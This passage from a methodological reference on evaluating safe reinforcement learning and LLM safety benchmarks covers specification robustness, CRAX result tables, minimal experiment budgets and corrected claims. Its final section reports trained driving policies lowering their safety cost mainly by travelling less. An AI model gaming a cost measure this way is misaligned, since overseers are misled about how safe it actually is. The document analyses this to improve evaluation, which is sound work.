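These percentages come from only 70 questions, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

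Question format also helps explain the map-reduce result. That scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. Restoring them on a sample of 200 questions recovered 40% to 91% of the lost safety for four models, but none for Llama 4. Some of the apparent loss therefore probably came from changing the question.

The 18 specifications do not vary the answer format or the scoring method, though both can matter a great deal. An earlier version of the paper identified refusals by keywords, contrary to the registered plan. Gringras later found that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A result of 18 out of 18 therefore shows robustness only to the choices that the specifications vary.

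### Eight readings of the CRAX results

The table below applies the same approach on a small scale to the results that Tomilin and colleagues published for CRAX. It combines two tolerances, two ranking rules, and two sets of levels. The smaller set leaves out the three levels where unconstrained PPO already met the limit of 25. The counts are this reference's own calculation from the published averages.

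| Average cost that passes | Levels counted | Most wins | Highest safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25 | all 24 | P3O, 8 | PPO-Lagrangian, 96% |
| Below 25 | 21 with a binding limit | P3O, 7 | PPO-Lagrangian, 95% |
| Up to 30 | all 24 | CRPO, 7 | PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and P3O, 100% |
| Up to 30 | 21 with a binding limit | CRPO, 7 | PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and P3O, 100% |

P3O and PPO-Lagrangian each rank first or tie for first in four of the eight cells. These equal counts don't make the methods equally good, because the two ranking rules measure different things. An analyst should therefore calculate the share of supporting specifications separately for each rule.

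Removing the non-binding levels never changes the leader, but it makes some leads smaller. Under the strict rule, P3O's lead over FOCOPS shrinks from two wins to one. With costs up to 30 allowed, CRPO leads FOCOPS by one win on the 21 levels. Rounding in CRPO's cost on Humanoid Velocity could turn that lead into a tie between CRPO, FOCOPS and P3O.

The table supports this claim: "On CRAX, with every method trained for a cost limit of 25 using the published settings, PPO-Lagrangian had or tied for the highest safe share under both tolerances. P3O won the most levels when the average cost had to be below 25, and CRPO won the most when costs up to 30 were allowed." The table doesn't support calling any of the three the best safe method. All eight cells also use the same training runs, so they can't show whether the order would hold with new seeds, different tuning or another limit.

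### Who decides which choices are defensible

Gringras listed 29 decisions before collecting data. With only two options each, they would give more than 500 million specifications. Gringras planned to run between 1,000 and 2,000, but the published analyses have 18 and 384. Someone always has to choose which specifications to run, and that choice affects the result.

Adding even a reasonable option can change the share. Over all 24 CRAX levels, P3O has the most wins at one of the two tolerances above. Adding a 10% tolerance, at which it also has the most wins, would raise its share from one half to two thirds with no new data. Authors should show the result for each option as well as the overall share.

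An option belongs in the analysis if it answers the same question as the claim and an informed person could defend it without knowing the results. A tolerance of 20% is defensible if the limit is only a customary number, but not if exceeding it damages the equipment. Dropping the highest costs as outliers is not defensible for a safety claim. Common practice is not enough of a defence either, since researchers still use methods that are hard to defend, such as counting refusals by keywords.

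The authors can draft the list, but they shouldn't decide it alone, because they usually want their own method to win. They could publish it before the final runs and invite the developers of competing methods to add to it. A competitor might propose an unreasonable option to weaken the result, but readers could see this if the authors report each option separately. Decisions about acceptable harm, such as the limit and the tolerance, should come from the people who will use the system or be exposed to it. Statisticians can advise on intervals but have no special authority over how many collisions are acceptable.

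### What existing guidance leaves out

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest guide to experiments of this kind, and it recommends working in two stages. Researchers first compare settings with several runs each, widening the range of values if the best one lies at its edge. They then run the chosen settings again, adding runs if the results are still too uncertain. The guide also distinguishes demonstrations, which show what a system can do, from scientific studies, which test a stated hypothesis under controlled conditions. A claim that one method is safer than another needs a scientific study.

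Patterson and colleagues also warn against dropping outliers. Animal learning researchers sometimes exclude animals that perform badly, because they have identified genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks, but reinforcement learning researchers rarely have such a reason to discard a run. Dropping outliers is an even bigger problem when evaluating safety, because the discarded run may be the dangerous one. But the guide mostly measures performance by return, so researchers still have to decide how to choose a cost limit, when to call a method feasible and how to rank a safe method against one with a higher return.

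Conference checklists are broader but less specific. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether their claims match their results, how they chose their settings, whether they report error bars and how much computing they used. Authors could answer all of these questions well and still use an unexplained limit of 25 and a safety rule they chose after seeing the results.

NIST AI 800-2, from the US standards agency, covers automated benchmark tests of models, and the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". According to Gringras, neither requires developers to test safety in both answer formats or inside the scaffold they plan to use. Gringras recommends both tests and also suggests reporting the number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the change in the unsafe share. For map-reduce this is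 1/0.073, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

Papers also often omit evaluation dates and model versions. An audit cited by Gringras found that only 18.4% of 4,766 papers on language models stated when the evaluation took place. The date matters because a provider can change the model behind a name. Researchers can also mix up versions even in careful work. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because an older version of Gemini had produced them.

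### A minimum version for small groups

Rigorous comparisons can require more computing than small groups have. Highly cited papers commonly use one to five seeds, and Jordan and colleagues estimate in *Position* that getting reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the equivalent of their two-week CRAX evaluation would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium. If reviewers required experiments of that size, few small groups could publish.

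Most of the eight items, however, need little or no extra computing. Explaining a limit, fixing a rule in advance and publishing a spreadsheet mainly take care. Additional runs, tuning, tasks and limits take much more computing, but a small group can do fewer of these if it makes a narrower claim.

A reasonable minimum is to compare the new method with the strongest available baseline on three tasks, with one limit per task:

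| Purpose | Training runs |
|---|---|
| One unconstrained run per task, to check that the limit binds | 3 |
| Four settings per method on one task, two runs each | 16 |
| Ten final runs per method on each task | 60 |
| Total | 79 |

Doing 79 runs would take about 15 days on one processor, based on the average of 4.7 hours that Tetteh and Fleming needed for a PPO-Lagrangian run on MetaDrive Hard. For comparison, the main CRAX results needed 1,920 runs. A single unconstrained run is enough if its cost is far above the limit, but a close result needs more runs. An appendix can list all 60 final results, and recalculating the ranking under two tolerances takes minutes.

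This version can't show how the methods compare on other tasks or at other safety limits, and it will miss small differences. But spreading the same budget over 13 tasks, with three runs per method, would tell a group less about any one task. Reviewers should ask whether the evidence supports the claim as written, rather than automatically ask for more tasks. Otherwise a long checklist mostly helps large laboratories, which can complete every item without necessarily making a better argument.

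### Three claims and their corrections

Weak claims usually leave out the conditions under which they hold. The corrections below use results from earlier sections. The interval in the first row is this reference's own calculation from the figures Spoor and colleagues published for ten runs.

| Weak claim | Corrected wording |
|---|---|
| "PPO-Lagrangian is safe on Circle." | "With a limit of 10, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 9.6 over ten runs on Circle (95% interval 7.9 to 11.3). The average was within the limit, but the true average could be above it." |
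| "Rewards based on images make driving safer." | "On MetaDrive Hard, with ten runs per method, the bonus lowered the catastrophe rate by 12.2 points (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8) in familiar scenarios. On Easy, with three runs per method, the rate was 18.7 points higher with the bonus." |
| "The policy with the lowest cost is the best at avoiding barriers." | "On the race track, policies with lower costs mostly travelled less, and none completed a stage of the route. The costs don't show which policy drives more safely." |

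The third correction matters whenever an agent can reduce its cost by doing less. Tetteh and Fleming tested 20 trained policies on the harder race track for a total of 1,000 episodes. Across six groups of runs, the correlation between average cost and distance travelled was 0.98, but two of the groups account for much of it. In the other four, the distances were similar but the highest average cost was 2.5 times the lowest, so distance doesn't explain every difference in cost. A table with distance and completed stages beside cost would let readers see both facts.
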